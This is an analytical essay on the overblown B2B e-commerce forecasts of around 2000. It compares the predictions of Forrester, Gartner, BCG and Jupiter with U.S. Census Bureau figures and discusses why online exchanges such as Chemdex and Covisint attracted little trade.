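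Analysts can infer almost nothing about the ceiling from early data. Suppose 0.3 per cent of an industry's trade is online and the share is roughly doubling each year. With a ceiling of 40 per cent, an S-curve reaches 1.2 per cent after two years and 26 per cent after eight. With a ceiling of 10 per cent, the figures are 1.1 per cent and 9 per cent. An analyst in the second year cannot tell these curves apart and has to rely on judgement. Metcalfe and colleagues judged that 27 per cent of European trade in mining and metals would be online by 2006. Three large metals companies had told them to expect 0, 4 and 8 per cent of the companies' products to be sold online in 2002.

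Finally, Forrester estimated how much online trade would go through marketplaces. It scored each industry on product fit (standardisation, perishability and the volume of transactions) and industry readiness (how fragmented the industry was, how complicated its distribution was, and how unpredictable supply and demand were). These criteria are sensible, and they overlap with the product features that Malone and colleagues had identified. But the estimated shares ranged only from 45 to 74 per cent. Even in aerospace and defence, where a few huge buyers order parts made to their own designs, Forrester expected marketplaces to carry nearly half of online trade.

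The index could therefore rank industries, but the high starting level must have come from elsewhere in the model. One likely source is an assumption about liquidity. Forrester expected marketplaces to move beyond "basic issues of critical mass" from 2001, but most never did. Much later, in *US B2B E-Commerce Will Reach $3 Trillion By 2027*, Forrester put marketplaces at 1 per cent of American B2B e-commerce, though perhaps using a different definition.

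### Three estimates multiplied together

A forecast of marketplace trade is the product of three numbers:

*marketplace trade = total trade between firms × share of it online × share of online trade through marketplaces*

Gartner's calculation for 2004 was $105 trillion × 6.9% × 37%, or $2.7 trillion. An error in any one factor changes the result by the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. The table below changes Gartner's factors one at a time and then all together. The smaller total comes from the investment bank Bear Stearns, and the 15 per cent marketplace share matches what some analysts believed by 2001. The halved online share is only an illustration.

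| Change | Total trade | Online share | Online trade | Marketplace share | Marketplace trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $105tn | 6.9% | $7.3tn | 37% | $2.7tn |
| Smaller total | $60tn | 6.9% | $4.2tn | 37% | $1.5tn |
| Half the online share | $105tn | 3.5% | $3.6tn | 37% | $1.4tn |
| Smaller marketplace share | $105tn | 6.9% | $7.3tn | 15% | $1.1tn |
| All three | $60tn | 3.5% | $2.1tn | 15% | $0.3tn |

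No single change looks drastic, but together they shrink the forecast by almost nine-tenths.

Forecasters disagreed about the total value of trade between firms, online and offline, as well as the share that would move online. MediaPost's *Illusive Assumptions* (2001) summarised a comparison of their estimates by Steve Butler, then at eMarketer. Bear Stearns multiplied American GDP by 1.51 to estimate trade between firms, adjusted the ratio for other countries and arrived at $60 trillion for the world in 2004. Forrester's total was $79.2 trillion and Gartner's was $105 trillion. Forrester expected 8 per cent of its total to be online and Gartner expected 7 per cent, so Gartner forecast more online trade in dollars despite expecting a smaller share to move online. MediaPost advised readers to compare the percentages and ignore the dollar figures.

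GDP is the wrong measure to compare with Gartner's $7.29 trillion forecast, because it counts only the value that each firm adds, not the full price at every resale. An editor once told an E-Commerce Times columnist that the forecast couldn't be right because it was bigger than American GDP, but it was a little smaller.

### Plans, definitions and other people's numbers

More than 90 per cent of the firms in Forrester's February 2000 report said they planned to buy and sell online, and its announcement predicted that an overwhelming majority would be doing so within two years. Another Forrester survey, which the Boston Fed quoted that September, found that only about a quarter of firms would use the internet for any B2B transaction in 2000. These findings could both be true, since some firms may have planned to start later. But a firm that planned to order only stationery online would still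 count as planning to buy online, and its answer would not show whether it would buy steel that way. Forrester's analyst admitted that most firms expected to join marketplaces without being sure how. Forrester did not publish how it converted firms' plans into dollar forecasts, so it is only an inference that its model gave stated plans too much weight.

Jupiter, which mostly covered consumers, relied heavily on interviews with internet companies. A former analyst said in Salon's *Jupiter shoots for the moon* (1999) that the companies often brought a publicist, and that what they said "may be a lot of spin". Jupiter said it used secret metrics and projection models. Its founder, who had left to run another company, described the work as puzzling out the market "plus voodoo".

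Definitions made an even bigger difference, above all whether they included EDI. For 1998, Forrester counted $43 billion of American online trade between firms. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counted $671 billion, according to InternetNews' *Higher Growth Rates Predicted for B2B E-Commerce*, because it included $579 billion of EDI over private networks. From that larger base, BCG needed growth of only 33 per cent a year to reach $2.8 trillion. Including EDI also helps to explain why BCG expected $4.8 trillion in the US alone in 2004, while Gartner, according to InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004*, expected $2.84 trillion for all of North America.

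Nobody knew the size of EDI either. The OECD's *Growth of Electronic Commerce* (1999) put it at between $150 billion and $250 billion, so the Commerce Department's figure of $3 trillion for 2000, which Harting and others repeated, looks more like another estimate than a measurement. Even purely internet trade was hard to measure afterwards. Gartner estimated worldwide B2B trade in 2000 at $433 billion, while Computing's *Corrosive clairvoyants hinder progress* (2002) reported estimates of $200 billion from Morgan Stanley and $600 billion from Forrester.

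The OECD's 1999 study compared twelve forecasts of total e-commerce for about 2000 to 2002, which ranged from $10 billion to $1.5 trillion. The OECD presumed that such gaps came from differences in coverage, definitions and methods, which the firms rarely disclosed. Its own headline estimates, which it called "very speculative", were among the highest available, partly because sales at leading online merchants suggested that growth might beat expectations.

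Forecasters may also have used one another's published figures as a starting point. eMarketer compiled its forecast from those of other firms, and most research firms drew on the 1997 US Economic Census. Journalists also used one forecast to support another. E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections* called Gartner's worldwide figure consistent with BCG's and Forrester's forecasts for the US, which it extended by a year to $3.7 trillion and $2.1 trillion, respectively, for 2004. It did not mention that BCG's figure included EDI. Forrester's next forecast for 2004 was $2.7 trillion. Forrester may have raised its number because its rivals had published larger ones, but it had also just seen two years of fast growth, and no document shows which mattered more.

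### What a large number was worth

The OECD had pointed out in 1997 that research firms might favor forecasts of large, fast-growing markets, since they would presumably sell more advice if the market looked bigger. Salon later found that Forrester included calls with the media in its standard performance goals for new analysts. A research executive told the E-Commerce Times columnist that "big numbers get headlines", and a marketing expert explained that headlines bring calls from reporters and then from clients.

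Start-ups needed the forecasts too. Elstein reported that more than 200 internet companies cited Forrester in their share-offering documents in 1998 and 1999. A fund manager told him that companies with no track record could forecast huge growth and "attribute what they were saying to someone else". A former Jupiter client told Salon that you used Jupiter's service if you liked its figures, and another firm's if you didn't. If many clients chose forecasts this way, the largest ones would have spread furthest even if every analyst was honest.

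In response, Forrester's chief executive told Elstein that internet start-ups had never provided more than 4 per cent of its revenue, and that its forecasts would "prove to be conservative". Jupiter's vice-president said clients paid to learn what would fail, because anyone could tell them that the internet was booming. Forrester did predict the "imminent demise of most dot-com retailers" in April 2000. It also forecast that online mortgages would make up 2.7 per cent of the market that year, close to the 3 per cent that a trade association reported. But the chief executive of Meta Group, a rival, said that Forrester, Jupiter and to some extent his own firm had made inflated forecasts.

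The incentives are well documented, but there is no direct evidence that an analyst raised a particular figure to please a client or a reporter. Most of the critics Salon quoted were anonymous, and some had grievances. The underestimates of the 1990s also count against a purely commercial explanation, because Forrester and Jupiter were already selling advice when they made them. But by 1999 the rewards for a large number had grown, and there was more room for error in forecasts of trade between firms, for which official figures did not yet exist.

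### The sceptics

eMarketer announced its $1.255 trillion for 2003 at a time when worldwide forecasts ran from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Supply & Demand Chain Executive carried the news as *Finally, a Conservative Forecast*. It deserves credit for setting analysts' figures against GDP so that readers could see which were generous. But a low number was also a way to stand out, and eMarketer had no independent measurement behind it.

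An E-Commerce Times columnist warned in 2000 that research firms were setting targets nobody could reach. He did not think they were making the numbers up, but he suspected they were tempted to add an extra trillion to catch an editor's eye. He also doubted that the analysts would still be around when their forecasts could be checked. By February 2001 the magazine Upside was questioning whether research companies could be trusted at all. MediaPost's *On Trial* (2001) summarised the Upside article as a trial of Forrester, Gartner, Jupiter and International Data Corporation. However, one example that the Dutch publication Computable took from the article was a forecast that had been too low. Forrester had predicted in 1997 that American e-commerce would reach $6.6 billion in 2000, but it reached $17.3 billion.

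BCG published one of the largest forecasts, but it expected firms to use the internet mostly to reorder things from suppliers they already had. According to InternetNews' *B2B E-commerce Seen Growing*, BCG surveyed more than 260 buyers, sellers and marketplaces and predicted that 40 per cent of American purchasing would be online by 2004, but that only 11 per cent would involve negotiating a price online. Almost half of the companies said they almost always needed to talk offline to complete an online transaction.

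The Boston Fed reached a similar view but made no forecast. It noted that much of the online trade between firms involved used equipment, surplus stock and spot purchases of commodities, and that some manufacturers would keep avoiding unknown vendors because a missed delivery could shut down a factory. It thought the internet might mainly be a better way to deal with suppliers and customers a firm already knew.

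## The forecasts scored against official statistics

The U.S. Census Bureau published the first official estimates of electronic trade between American firms in March 2001, covering 1999. By then analysts had made most of their forecasts for 2003 to 2005. The Bureau's later reports show that firms moved much of their ordering onto computers, though more slowly than analysts expected. Very little of this trade seems to have gone through open markets.

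Two numbers show how wrong a forecast was. The ratio is the forecast amount divided by the actual amount, so a ratio of 2 means the forecast was twice the actual trade. The delay is the number of years between the target date and the year when trade reached the forecast level. Forecasts with the same ratio can have very different delays, depending on how fast trade grows. A forecast with a ratio of 2 comes true one year late if trade doubles every year, but about seven years late if trade grows by 10 per cent a year.

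### What the Census Bureau counted

The U.S. Census Bureau counts a sale as e-commerce if the buyer places the order online or the two sides settle the price and terms online, even if the buyer pays offline. The Bureau's *E-Stats Methodology* lists the internet, EDI networks and email among the systems that qualify. To estimate B2B trade, the Bureau adds the electronic sales of manufacturers to those of merchant wholesalers (firms that buy goods and resell them) and assumes that all their customers are firms. It also assumes that retailers and service companies sell only to consumers.

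The Census Bureau's first estimates were much too low. It put manufacturers' electronic shipments in 1999 at $485 billion, or 12 per cent of everything they shipped. A year later, its report *E-commerce 2000* raised that to $730 billion. The first questionnaire had gone to plant managers, and the second went mostly to accounting staff. Some plants that reported large electronic shipments for 2000 had reported none for 1999. Officials contacted nearly 400 plants to resolve the contradictions, and the corrections added almost $125 billion to the 1999 figure. New estimates for plants that had not replied added another $119 billion. The wholesalers' figure rose from $134 billion to $183 billion, partly because some firms had not realised that EDI sales counted, although the instructions listed them.

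The government's first survey missed a third of manufacturers' electronic trade, so it is less surprising that research firms disagreed about its size. Later revisions were smaller but still matter when scoring the forecasts. The Bureau raised its B2B total for 2004 by 4 per cent after a year, and its total for 2005 by 8 per cent.

### Total electronic trade

Forrester forecast in February 2000 that American firms would buy $2.7 trillion of goods from each other online in 2004. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* put B2B e-commerce that year at $1.82 trillion. The forecast was about 1.5 times that figure and 1.4 times the revised total of $1.89 trillion.

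The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2005* put the total for 2005 at $2.21 trillion. The total first passed Forrester's level in 2006, when it reached $2.72 trillion according to *E-commerce 2006*. The margin was narrow, but *E-commerce 2007* revised the 2006 total up to $2.76 trillion and gave $3.08 trillion for 2007. On this measure Forrester was two years early, which is good for a five-year forecast of a new technology.

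The same totals can score the other forecasts for American B2B trade.

| Forecast | Target year | Forecast | Census total | Ratio | Level reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, late 1998 | 2003 | $1.3tn | $1.60tn | 0.8 | By 2003 | None |
| Boston Consulting Group, December 1999 | 2003 | $2.8tn | $1.60tn | 1.8 | 2007 | 4 years |
| Forrester, February 2000 | 2004 | $2.7tn | $1.82tn | 1.5 | 2006 | 2 years |
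| Boston Consulting Group, 2000 | 2004 | $4.8tn | $1.82tn | 2.6 | After 2008 | 5 years or more |
| Jupiter, 2000 | 2005 | $6.3tn | $2.21tn | 2.8 | After 2008 | 4 years or more |

Forrester's 1998 forecast covered only trade over the internet, while the Census totals also include EDI and came to $913 billion in 1999. EDI orders that firms were already sending when Forrester made its forecast therefore count in its favor, and the forecast even looks too cautious. Boston Consulting Group's forecasts included EDI, so the comparison is fairer to them, and they did worse than Forrester's.

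The Census Bureau asked only merchant wholesalers how much of their e-commerce was EDI, and it left out the sales offices that manufacturers own. In 2004 EDI carried 85 per cent of these wholesalers' e-commerce. The evidence for manufacturers is older and rougher. In mid-2000, plants that took online orders mainly over EDI networks accounted for two-thirds of electronic shipments, and plants that mainly used the internet accounted for 5 per cent.

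If EDI also made up 85 per cent of the whole B2B total, only about $270 billion was left for other internet trade, and Forrester's forecast of $2.7 trillion was 10 times that. This ratio is probably too high, because the Bureau also counted EDI messages sent over the internet as EDI. The ratio for all internet trade is therefore between 1.5 and 10, and the manufacturers' figures suggest that it was well above 1.5.

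The delay also looks longer without EDI. EDI's share of merchant wholesalers' e-commerce had fallen to 73.5 per cent by 2007. Applying that share to the overall total leaves about $820 billion of other electronic trade, less than a third of what Forrester had forecast for 2004. Most of the fall in EDI's share came between 2005 and 2006, when it dropped from 83.5 to 75.5 per cent. The Bureau drew a new sample of wholesalers around then, so part of the fall may not be real.

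Transfers within firms also inflate the total, because a manufacturer reports everything that leaves a plant, including goods bound for another plant of the same company. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* gives the example of a car assembly plant that orders components electronically from a parts maker with the same owner. The order counts even though no trade between firms takes place. The Bureau did not say what share of the total such orders made up, but it could be large, since makers of transport equipment accounted for 35 per cent of manufacturers' electronic shipments in 2004.

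The Census total also counts some goods twice. Suppose a valve maker sells a valve to a wholesaler for $85 and the wholesaler sells it to the pump maker for $100, both electronically. The total rises by $185, which is reasonable because a forecast of all B2B trade should include both sales. But if the valve maker ships the valve to its own sales office, and the office sells it to the pump maker, the total can include both steps although only one sale took place. Manufacturers' sales offices had $373 billion of electronic sales in 2004. Without them, the total is $1.45 trillion, and Forrester's ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.9.

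The Bureau's surveys did not cover farming, mining, utilities, construction, or wholesale agents, brokers and online exchanges, which makes the forecasts look further off than they were. Leaving out the exchanges matters less than it might seem, because a manufacturer that won an order through an exchange would still have reported the shipment.

Rising prices also helped the dollar total reach the forecast. Forrester's $2.7 trillion would have been 30 per cent of the manufacturing and wholesale trade that the Bureau covered in 2004, but the actual electronic share was 20 per cent. The share was still only 26 per cent in 2006, when the dollar total passed $2.7 trillion, and 28 per cent in 2007, so as a share of trade the forecast was more than three years early. Boston Consulting Group had predicted that 40 per cent of American purchasing would be online by 2004, twice the share that the Bureau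 found.

The forecasts of total electronic trade were most wrong about its growth rate. For Forrester's forecasts to come true, trade had to roughly double every year. It grew by about 10 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004, excluding manufacturers' sales offices, which the Bureau did not survey in the early years. Electronic shipments rose from 18 to 23 per cent of the manufacturing total over those four years. These figures show little sign of "hypergrowth", though internet orders could have grown much faster than the total while they were a small part of it.

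### Trade through open markets

Forrester expected $1.43 trillion of trade, 53 per cent of its $2.7 trillion forecast, to go through online marketplaces. The U.S. Census Bureau published no figure for marketplaces alone in 2004. Its closest figure is in *Estimated Sales and Commissions of Electronic Markets, Agents, Brokers, and Commission Merchants*, which covers businesses that arrange wholesale trade between other firms. These businesses sold $532 billion of goods in 2004. Even if all these sales had taken place on online exchanges, Forrester's forecast would have been 2.7 times the actual amount. By 2007 their sales had reached $689 billion, still less than half the forecast.

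This figure is only a rough ceiling because it could miss some exchange trade. An exchange whose owner was mainly a software company could be classified in a different industry. The figure could also miss trade that began on an exchange and continued elsewhere. After a FreeMarkets auction, for instance, the buyer might order parts from the winning supplier for a year, and nobody would need to report those orders as an exchange's sales. The ceiling is far too high in another respect, because most of the businesses it covers were ordinary agents and brokers.

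The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2002 Economic Census Wholesale Trade* lists 95 "business to business electronic markets", with 1,412 employees and $2.8 billion in sales. That was 0.06 per cent of the $4.6 trillion in total wholesale trade. Agents and brokers sold $480 billion in the same year. Forrester's forecast for 2004 was about 500 times the electronic markets' 2002 sales. The comparison is inexact because the years differ and the census missed some exchanges, but no plausible correction would bring the two figures close.

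The EDI figures provide a separate check, since EDI orders normally pass between firms that already know each other. If EDI carried 85 per cent of merchant wholesalers' e-commerce in 2004, at most about 15 per cent, or $68 billion, came from marketplaces, wholesalers' own websites, email and everything else combined. Some exchanges may have passed orders on to sellers in EDI format, which would raise the limit a little, but probably not close to 53 per cent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Industry Statistics Sampler* notes that wholesalers often deal with long-standing clients, and most of their electronic orders evidently came from such clients.

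Counts of the exchanges vary widely. DeSanti put the number at 600 in June 2000, a study by George Day of the Wharton School and Adam Fein of the research firm Pembroke Consulting estimated 1,500 for that year, and Butler put the peak at 2,000. New launches cannot explain the gap, because at Harting's rate of about one a day, DeSanti's 600 would have grown to only about 800 by December. The higher counts probably included smaller sites or used a looser definition of an exchange.

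Day and Fein's figures are the most useful because they cover two dates. Supply House Times, a trade magazine, reported their finding that only 700 exchanges were left in July 2002, slightly less than half the number in 2000. They thought fewer than 200 were likely to survive through 2003. That figure could easily be mistaken for a count, but it was a forecast, and many earlier forecasts about the industry had been wrong. Luomakoski's account of widespread closures by the end of 2003 is consistent with Day and Fein's forecast but includes no number.

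Day and Fein found 700 exchanges in 2002, while the government found 95. The government counted only workplaces that had paid staff and ran an electronic market as their main business. The other exchanges may have belonged to companies in other industries or had no employees of their own. If all 700 had sold as much on average as the 95 did, about $29 million each, their combined sales would have been $20 billion, or 1.4 per cent of Forrester's forecast for marketplaces. A few very large exchanges among the roughly 600 the government didn't count could raise that total considerably, but it would have to be 70 times as large to match the forecast.

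The forecast that open markets would carry most online trade was therefore much less accurate than the forecast of total trade. It was at least 2.7 times the official figure, and probably far more, because that figure consisted mostly of trade through ordinary brokers. The official statistics show no year in which marketplace trade reached the forecast $1.43 trillion, so a delay cannot be measured.

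### Online shopping

Forrester forecast that online retail sales would reach $184 billion in 2004. That was 2.6 times the $71 billion the Bureau counted, and 2.4 times the revised figure of $76 billion.

Forrester's $184 billion forecast may cover more than the Census figure does. Forrester expected sales to rise ninefold in five years, so it must have started from about $20 billion in 1999, when the Census Bureau counted $15 billion. Forrester may have overestimated that year's sales, or it may have included travel, which the Bureau classes as a service. If Forrester's definition also covered a third more sales than the Bureau's in 2004, the comparable outcome is about $95 billion, and the forecast was 1.9 times that.

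A more generous test is to add all the online revenue of the service industries that the Bureau surveyed, including travel agents, stockbrokers and publishers. The total for 2004 is then $130 billion, or $159 billion after revision. Both totals include some revenue from business customers, and both are below the $184 billion that Forrester forecast. The forecast was too high on every version of the official figures, though the size of the error depends on what Forrester meant by retail.

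Online retail sales took much longer to reach the forecast level. They were $127 billion in 2007, $132 billion in 2008 and only $30 billion in the first quarter of 2009. The delay was at least six years, compared with two for Forrester's B2B total, even though online shopping grew faster, by about 26 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004. Online retail had started from almost nothing, without the decades of EDI trade included in the B2B total.

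Shoppers did eventually start buying online in large numbers. They spent $327 billion online in the first quarter of 2026, or 17 per cent of all retail sales, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

### What happened after 2004

The share of trade that firms conduct electronically kept rising long after most analysts had lost interest in B2B exchanges.

| Year | Manufacturing | Merchant wholesale | Retail |
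|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 2004 | 23.4% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| 2007 | 35% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| 2019 | 67.8% | 33% | 11% |
| 2023 | 67.6% | 35.9% | 15.4% |

These are mostly the first published figures for each year. The wholesale share for 2000 excludes manufacturers' sales offices and the 2004 share includes them, which accounts for part of the increase. The 2023 row comes from a new survey that replaced several older ones. Net Solutions' *How much of B2B commerce is digital?* reproduces the new survey's results and some of the 2019 results.

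By 2018 manufacturers were taking 67.3 per cent of their orders by value electronically, nearly $4 trillion. The change reached industries that took few electronic orders in 1999, such as paper making, where the share rose from 9.8 to 75.9 per cent. An undated forecast that most trade in manufactured goods would become electronic would now look right. The share has hardly moved since 2018, so it seems to have a ceiling of around two-thirds, which it took about twenty years to reach.

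The recent figures call for some caution. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Questions for Legacy Annual Surveys and the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* shows that in 2022 the Bureau asked manufacturers about goods that customers had ordered over electronic networks, or "whose movement was controlled or coordinated" over them, but the instructions referred only to online orders. A manufacturer that read the question literally could have included a phone order that it tracked by computer. The response rate for wholesalers' electronic sales in 2022, weighted by size, was only 40.4 per cent, and the Bureau advised readers to be careful with the estimate.

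Most of these figures still combine EDI and web sales. The Bureau published a split for 2007, although Net Solutions, which builds online shops and so has an interest in the distinction, complained that the last official American one was for 2000. More recent evidence has to come from Europe. Citing the statistics office Eurostat, Net Solutions reported that firms in the European Union made 11 per cent of their turnover through EDI-type sales in 2024 and 8 per cent through websites and apps. The 8 per cent includes sales to consumers and sales through firms' own websites, so open B2B marketplaces must have accounted for much less.

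In 2019, UK firms outside finance with at least ten employees sold £334 billion over EDI and £335 billion through websites. Website sales had more than trebled in ten years, while EDI sales had grown by about a quarter. These figures include sales to consumers, and ordering from a regular supplier through its website is no more an open-market purchase than ordering from it over EDI.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Economic Census Highlights Industries That Notably Changed Between 2017 and 2022* reported that the revenue of American B2B marketplaces rose by 380.5 per cent, or $11.8 billion, over that period, which implies that it was about $3 billion in 2017 and $15 billion in 2022. If the Bureau measured revenue in the same way as in 2002, when sales were $2.8 billion, then marketplaces hardly grew in the fifteen years after the crash, and shrank after adjusting for inflation.

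The 2002 figure and the later ones may not measure the same thing. The 2002 figure appears to be the value of the goods sold, but the later figures could be only the fees that marketplaces charged. At the 1 per cent commission that exchanges typically charged in 2000, $15 billion in fees would mean $1.5 trillion of trade, slightly more than Forrester had forecast for 2004. The later figures are more likely to be total sales, because the older tables for this industry list total sales and commissions separately and use total sales as the headline number. In that case, marketplaces in 2022 sold about 1 per cent of what Forrester had forecast for 2004.

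## Why suppliers and established firms kept their trade off the exchanges

A new exchange starts with no trade. Valve buyers, for example, have no reason to use it until enough valve makers have joined, and the makers have no reason to join until buyers are using it. Most exchanges never got past this stage. In January 2001 nearly all exchanges still handled an insignificant number of trades, according to *Dodging Icebergs* (2001) in the trade magazine eWeek.

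Many established suppliers could lose money by joining an industrial exchange. This made the exchanges harder to build than marketplaces such as eBay, which also started from nothing but became huge. Suppose a valve maker sells $10 million a year to regular customers. An exchange might bring it $500,000 of new orders, on which it earns 10 per cent, or $50,000. But its regular customers can now see rivals' prices too. If they use those prices to bargain the valve maker down by 1 per cent, it loses $100,000.

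Suppliers with few customers had less to lose by joining an exchange, so the sellers most willing to join were probably the ones buyers knew least. Established suppliers were warier. In eWeek's *Bare Markets*, an executive at a medical device maker said the company's main fear was that its products would become commodities, each with a name, a short description and a price in somebody else's catalogue. By April 2001 suppliers had seen little benefit in competing only on price and "stayed away in droves", according to eWeek's *New B2B Sweet Spot?* (2001).

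Joining also cost money. Awrey Bakeries, a Michigan firm that sold baked goods to restaurants, was under pressure to join two or three food-service exchanges, each with its own entry fees and set-up costs. In IT World Canada's *Putting the squeeze on suppliers*, its computing director said an exchange made sense for a giant company that could cut 50 jobs by handling orders more efficiently. Awrey had too few people processing orders to save much.

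### What a 2 per cent fee bought

Exchanges needed income before they had much trade. Luomakoski put the typical commission at 1 per cent, but many operators hoped for more. In a draft from about 2001, Day and Fein reported that exchanges were trying to charge sellers 2 to 5 per cent of gross sales. Chemdex, a marketplace for laboratory supplies, took about 5 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Chemdex Approach to B2B E-Commerce*.

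Suppose the pump maker orders $10,000 of valves every month. Handling an order by phone and fax costs it and its supplier $100 in staff time. An exchange cuts this to $20 but charges 2 per cent of the order's value. It can also introduce the pump maker to a new supplier whose valves are 5 per cent cheaper.

| | First order from the new supplier | Repeat order from a known supplier |
|---|---|---|
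| Saving on price | $500 | $0 |
| Saving on paperwork | $80 | $80 |
| Fee at 2% | $200 | $200 |
| Net gain to the two firms | $380 | –$120 |

The fee is worth paying for an introduction. Once the two firms know each other, though, they can deal directly at the new price, and each order they send through the exchange leaves them $120 worse off. It matters little that the seller formally pays the fee, since it will try to recover the money in its price. Most industrial buying consists of repeat orders, so an exchange that matched buyers and sellers well could still lose most of the trade it had created.

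The paperwork saving in this example is realistic. Susan Helper and John Paul MacDuffie, two researchers on the car industry, estimated that online buying could cut the cost of a purchase order from between $75 and $150 to between $10 and $30, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online journal. That is a saving of at most $140 per order, which is less than a 2 per cent fee on any order above $7,000.

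Sellers had little profit from which to pay the exchanges' fees. Day and Fein calculated that the fees would take more than half of a typical distributor's net margin. If that margin is 3 per cent, the distributor keeps $300 from a $10,000 order, and a 2 per cent fee takes $200 of that.

Competition pushed fees down, in some cases to 0.25 per cent. At that rate the pump maker's repeat order would cost only $25 in fees, and using the exchange would make sense. But an exchange that costs $20 million a year to run needs $1 billion of annual trade to break even at 2 per cent, and $8 billion at 0.25 per cent. Day and Fein wrote that the lower rate did not cover operating and capital costs. By April 2001 Rusty Braziel, who had founded the energy exchange Altra, was building software that let traders deal with each other directly. He told eWeek that without an exchange to pay for, there was no need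 for a revenue model.

### A study of eight industries

Day and Fein's counts of exchanges came from a larger study with the analyst Gregg Ruppersberger. They followed start-ups in electronic components, food service, health care, paper, construction, car parts for the repair trade, industrial maintenance supplies and groceries. Their main result, as reported by Supply House Times, was that 43 per cent of independent exchanges survived from April 2000 to July 2002.

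Day, Fein and Ruppersberger (2003), in *Shakeouts in Digital Markets*, explained the closures by distinguishing between "breakthrough" and "re-formed" markets. In a breakthrough market, new technology makes possible a kind of trade that hardly existed before. Their example was eBay, which let strangers all over the country sell each other things they would previously have sold at garage sales. In a re-formed market, the technology only makes an existing trade cheaper or quicker. Established firms in these markets already have customers, warehouses and trusted names, and they can add a website.

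They placed B2B exchanges among the re-formed markets. Fein told Supply & Demand Chain Executive that "B2B exchanges were late movers". Founders had hurried to open before rival exchanges did, but their real competitors were the distributors and brokers that buyers already used.

In construction, for example, architects, engineers and builders have to keep exchanging revised drawings, and Day and Fein thought the web had completely transformed this work. Buying materials online was much less useful, because more than 20,000 distributors supplied American building sites locally, and a contractor with a mobile phone could get a delivery the same day or the next morning.

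Many industrial buyers also did not want to meet more suppliers. According to Day and Fein, they had spent ten years cutting the number they dealt with, as Clemons and colleagues had predicted in 1993. Buyers cared more about the total cost of getting the right part on time than about a slightly lower price. An investor in one failed start-up admitted, "We thought buyers would want to surf the Web for industrial supplies."

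The study is better evidence than a collection of post-mortems because it covered survivors as well as failures, but it is still weak evidence about causes. Day and Fein's "litmus test" for a re-formed market was how much established firms could use their existing advantages, so saying that established firms win in re-formed markets nearly repeats the definition. All the B2B exchanges were in the re-formed group, so the study gives no survival rate for breakthrough markets to compare with the 43 per cent.

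Survival is also a poor measure of success, because some exchanges survived only by giving up open trading. The study's forecast of fewer than 200 survivors had a shaky basis. The corresponding figure in the draft was 180, which Forrester had projected in 2000 by assuming that each market had room for two or three open exchanges.

### Chemdex, SciQuest and Neoforma

Chemdex, one of the best-known independents, began in 1997, went public in 1999 and never made a profit. When it closed, it listed 1.7 million products from 2,200 suppliers and had 37,000 registered users, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Chemdex Calls It Quits* (2000).

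On 6 December 2000, Chemdex's parent company, Ventro, announced that it would shut both Chemdex and Promedix, its marketplace for specialist medical products (Ventro 2000). A Ventro vice-president said the two "did not reach liquidity at a rate acceptable to us" (DePalma 2000). Ventro laid off 235 people and wrote off about $400 million.

Chemdex struggled despite having plenty of sellers and a large catalogue. Ventro's chief executive, Dave Perry, blamed its independence. He told eWeek that the company had treated "you had to be independent" as holy, and that this was "just wrong". Without partners in the industry, Ventro had no direct ties to the customers it most wanted. Chemdex eventually formed an alliance with VWR, a large distributor of laboratory supplies, but too late. The last four exchanges Ventro started all had part-owners from the industries they served.

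SciQuest sold to the same kinds of laboratories and survived. It gave up its open exchange and built private marketplaces for about twenty large drug companies, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Neoforma also started as an open exchange, for medical products, but used the money from its share offering to become a software company. It then built marketplaces that helped hospitals and suppliers manage their existing relationships. Both companies stopped trying to match buyers with new suppliers and began working for established firms.

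Evidence from Europe also favours exchanges owned by firms in the industry. *What Drives Market Transactions in B2B Exchanges?* describes a 2003 survey of 32 exchanges that operated in more than one European country. Exchanges owned by established firms got 42 per cent of their revenue from transactions, compared with 16 per cent for those owned by financial investors. The share was 15 per cent for exchanges aimed at small businesses and 46 per cent for the rest. The sample is small, and an owner that sends its own orders through its exchange raises the transaction share even if no outsider joins. But the results still give some reason to doubt that neutrality, or a market full of small firms, would bring in trade.

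### Covisint

The carmakers found with Covisint that industry ownership did not guarantee success. There were only 92 consortium exchanges worldwide, less than 5 per cent of all online marketplaces, according to strategy+business, but they got a lot of attention because of who owned them. Renault and Nissan joined General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler in Covisint in April 2000, and the five made about half of the world's cars. The founders expected Covisint to handle $240 billion of parts a year and earn $5 billion, or about 2 per cent of that.

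Competition authorities worried that buyers this large could use a shared exchange against their suppliers or against rival exchanges. The Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation on 11 September 2000 but reserved the right to act later, because Covisint did not yet have operating rules to assess. The German authority was less concerned because it expected enough competition from other marketplaces, including FreeMarkets, Volkswagen's own system and the German suppliers' SupplyOn, according to *Antitrust Implications of B2Bs* (Bailey, 2001). Covisint opened with a mock auction on 29 September and began live trading on 3 October, so the reviews can have delayed it by a few months at most.

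Covisint's early results were promising. According to Helper and MacDuffie, it managed more than $33 billion of transactions in the first half of 2001, and Ford put its savings at $70 million, more than it had invested. The $33 billion is hard to reconcile with the government's count of $2.8 billion in sales for all American B2B electronic markets in 2002, though Covisint may have fallen outside that count, and an auction's value can include several years of orders. Even at $66 billion a year, Covisint would have handled less than 5 per cent of the marketplace trade that Forrester forecast for 2004.

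The auctions were also open only to "preferred bidders" chosen by the carmaker, who bid against each other for the contract. In *Covisint fails to move up into the fast lane* (Grant, 2002), Neil De Koker, who ran the suppliers' trade association, said many suppliers saw the auctions as a way to beat down the incumbent's price. He said a supplier that got 30 per cent of its business from one carmaker could not easily refuse to bid, because the carmaker might never invite it again.

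De Koker's association surveyed 70 suppliers that had taken part in 400 reverse auctions over a year. According to WardsAuto's *How Low Can You Go?*, only 60 of the auctions, or 15 per cent, led to a contract for any of the participants. De Koker concluded that carmakers were mostly testing how low prices could go. Covisint's spokesman replied that its auctions did produce contracts and that nobody would pay for an auction just to test a price.

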